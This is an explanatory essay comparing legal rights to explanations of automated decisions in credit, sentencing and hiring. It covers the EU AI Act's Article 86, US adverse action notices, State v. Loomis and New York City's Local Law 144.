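The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk because of their use. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026) and many hiring tools. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

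Unlike the GDPR's rules, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a model flags Dana's file for extra checks and a loan officer then refuses her, the lender would have to explain both the model's role and the officer's reason. That explanation might help Dana argue that the lender treated her file differently from others, but the article itself does not entitle her to a new decision or require the lender to tell her what to change.

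It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The act's general start date was August 2, 2026, which a July amendment left unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But that amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that define high-risk uses, such as credit and hiring, until December 2, 2027. Someone who wants an explanation now could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to a list of uses that is already part of the act.

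The amended transitional rules make that answer less convincing. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the postponed date, the act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. This covers every high-risk system now in use. Read literally, the rule would let a bank keep using an unchanged scoring system after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

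### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days to send this notice, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just tell an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

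A lender must give an applicant its reasons for refusing her credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must cite "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references" from a standard form.

But the reasons can be very short. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. A lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a fact counted against someone. Dana might receive a notice that lists late payments and debts but not how much either would have to change.

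Lenders that use a points system also have some choice about which reasons to give. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts two ways of finding them. The lender can compare an applicant's points on each fact with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the averages for Dana's scorecard, on which more points mean more risk, are as follows:

| | Dana | Average, just approved | Average, all applicants |
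|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Debts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Time in job | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Late payments are Dana's largest gap in both comparisons. The second largest is debts (0.5 points) when the comparison is with people who only just qualified, and income (0.7 points) when it is with all applicants. If the lender gave two reasons, it could lawfully name either debts or income as the second.

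A refusal notice is therefore a simple attribution, more useful for finding mistakes than for planning. If it cites late payments and Dana never paid late, she knows what to dispute. When a lender relies on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a free copy and challenge errors in it. Neither law gives her the right, available under the GDPR, to have a person at the lender reconsider an automated refusal.

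In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that an American lender may not use a model, however complicated, if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A second circular warned lenders against choosing reasons from the sample forms that did not match their actual reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

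The duty survived the withdrawal of the guidance because Congress wrote it into the statute. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not dispute what the withdrawn documents said. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that ended liability for disparate impact in July 2026, did not amend the requirements for refusal notices. Lenders now have less official guidance on applying the duty to complex models, and perhaps less reason to fear federal enforcement. Notices can't replace the disparate impact doctrine because they don't show how often the lender refuses other groups.

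### A secret score in Wisconsin

In sentencing, the leading American case allowed a court to use a score that nobody in the courtroom could fully explain. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge cited the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

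In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the company that developed COMPAS kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument because the score came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, which he could check for mistakes. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and later said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

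The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor. Any presentence report containing the score must also include five warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the facts and calculates the score.
- The score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk too often.
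- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The warnings describe the tool's weaknesses but do not explain anyone's score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate some defendants' risk does not learn by how much, or whether the current defendant is one of them. Loomis could correct a wrong entry about his past arrests, but he could not argue that the formula gave those arrests too much weight. The warnings also did not explain how he could have lowered his score.

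The justices had not seen the formula either. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Under the CJEU's approach to trade secrets, the company would have had to show the relevant information to a judge, who could then have decided what Loomis needed to see. The Wisconsin court allowed the formula to stay secret even though no judge had examined it, and the stakes were far higher than in the CJEU case, which concerned a phone contract.

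The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. That month, in *State v. Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a defendant was entitled to see the complete results of a different risk assessment, the LSI-R, which a lower court had used to set the conditions of his probation. The lower court had shown him only a summary, and the appeals court reasoned that he could not fairly challenge the information in the assessment without seeing all of it. The ruling protects a defendant's ability to check the facts, which Loomis already had, but does not establish a right to inspect a secret formula.

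### Notice and audits in hiring

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool, and list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

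The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law doesn't set a minimum. Employers also don't have to test for age bias, the main issue in the surviving collective action in *Mobley v. Workday*.

The law requires employers to tell candidates about the tool in general terms before the decision, but not to give reasons afterwards. Someone who knows that a tool will assess typing speed can practice, and someone who sees a low ratio for their group may have some evidence for a discrimination claim. But a rejected candidate can't find out what lowered their score and has no right under the law to appeal. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

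Few employers seem to provide even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers can decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

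Enforcement has not made up for this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge received only two complaints over about two years. The agency checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. A system that depends on complaints is unlikely to work well when candidates don't know software screened them.

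Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. This notice might prompt applicants to ask questions, but it doesn't give them the information to contest a rejection or do better next time. Federal law could give them more information if courts treated a vendor's hiring scores like credit reports. Employers would then have to give candidates a copy before rejecting them, and candidates could dispute errors. The CFPB took that view in a 2024 circular but withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with its guidance on loan refusals.

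California has adopted the American rule closest to the European ones. Its privacy regulations, completed in September 2025, require larger businesses, by January 1, 2027, to let people ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about them, including decisions about jobs. Like the GDPR's rules, they apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Employers whose recruiters consider each application can therefore still reject people without explaining any automated score they used.
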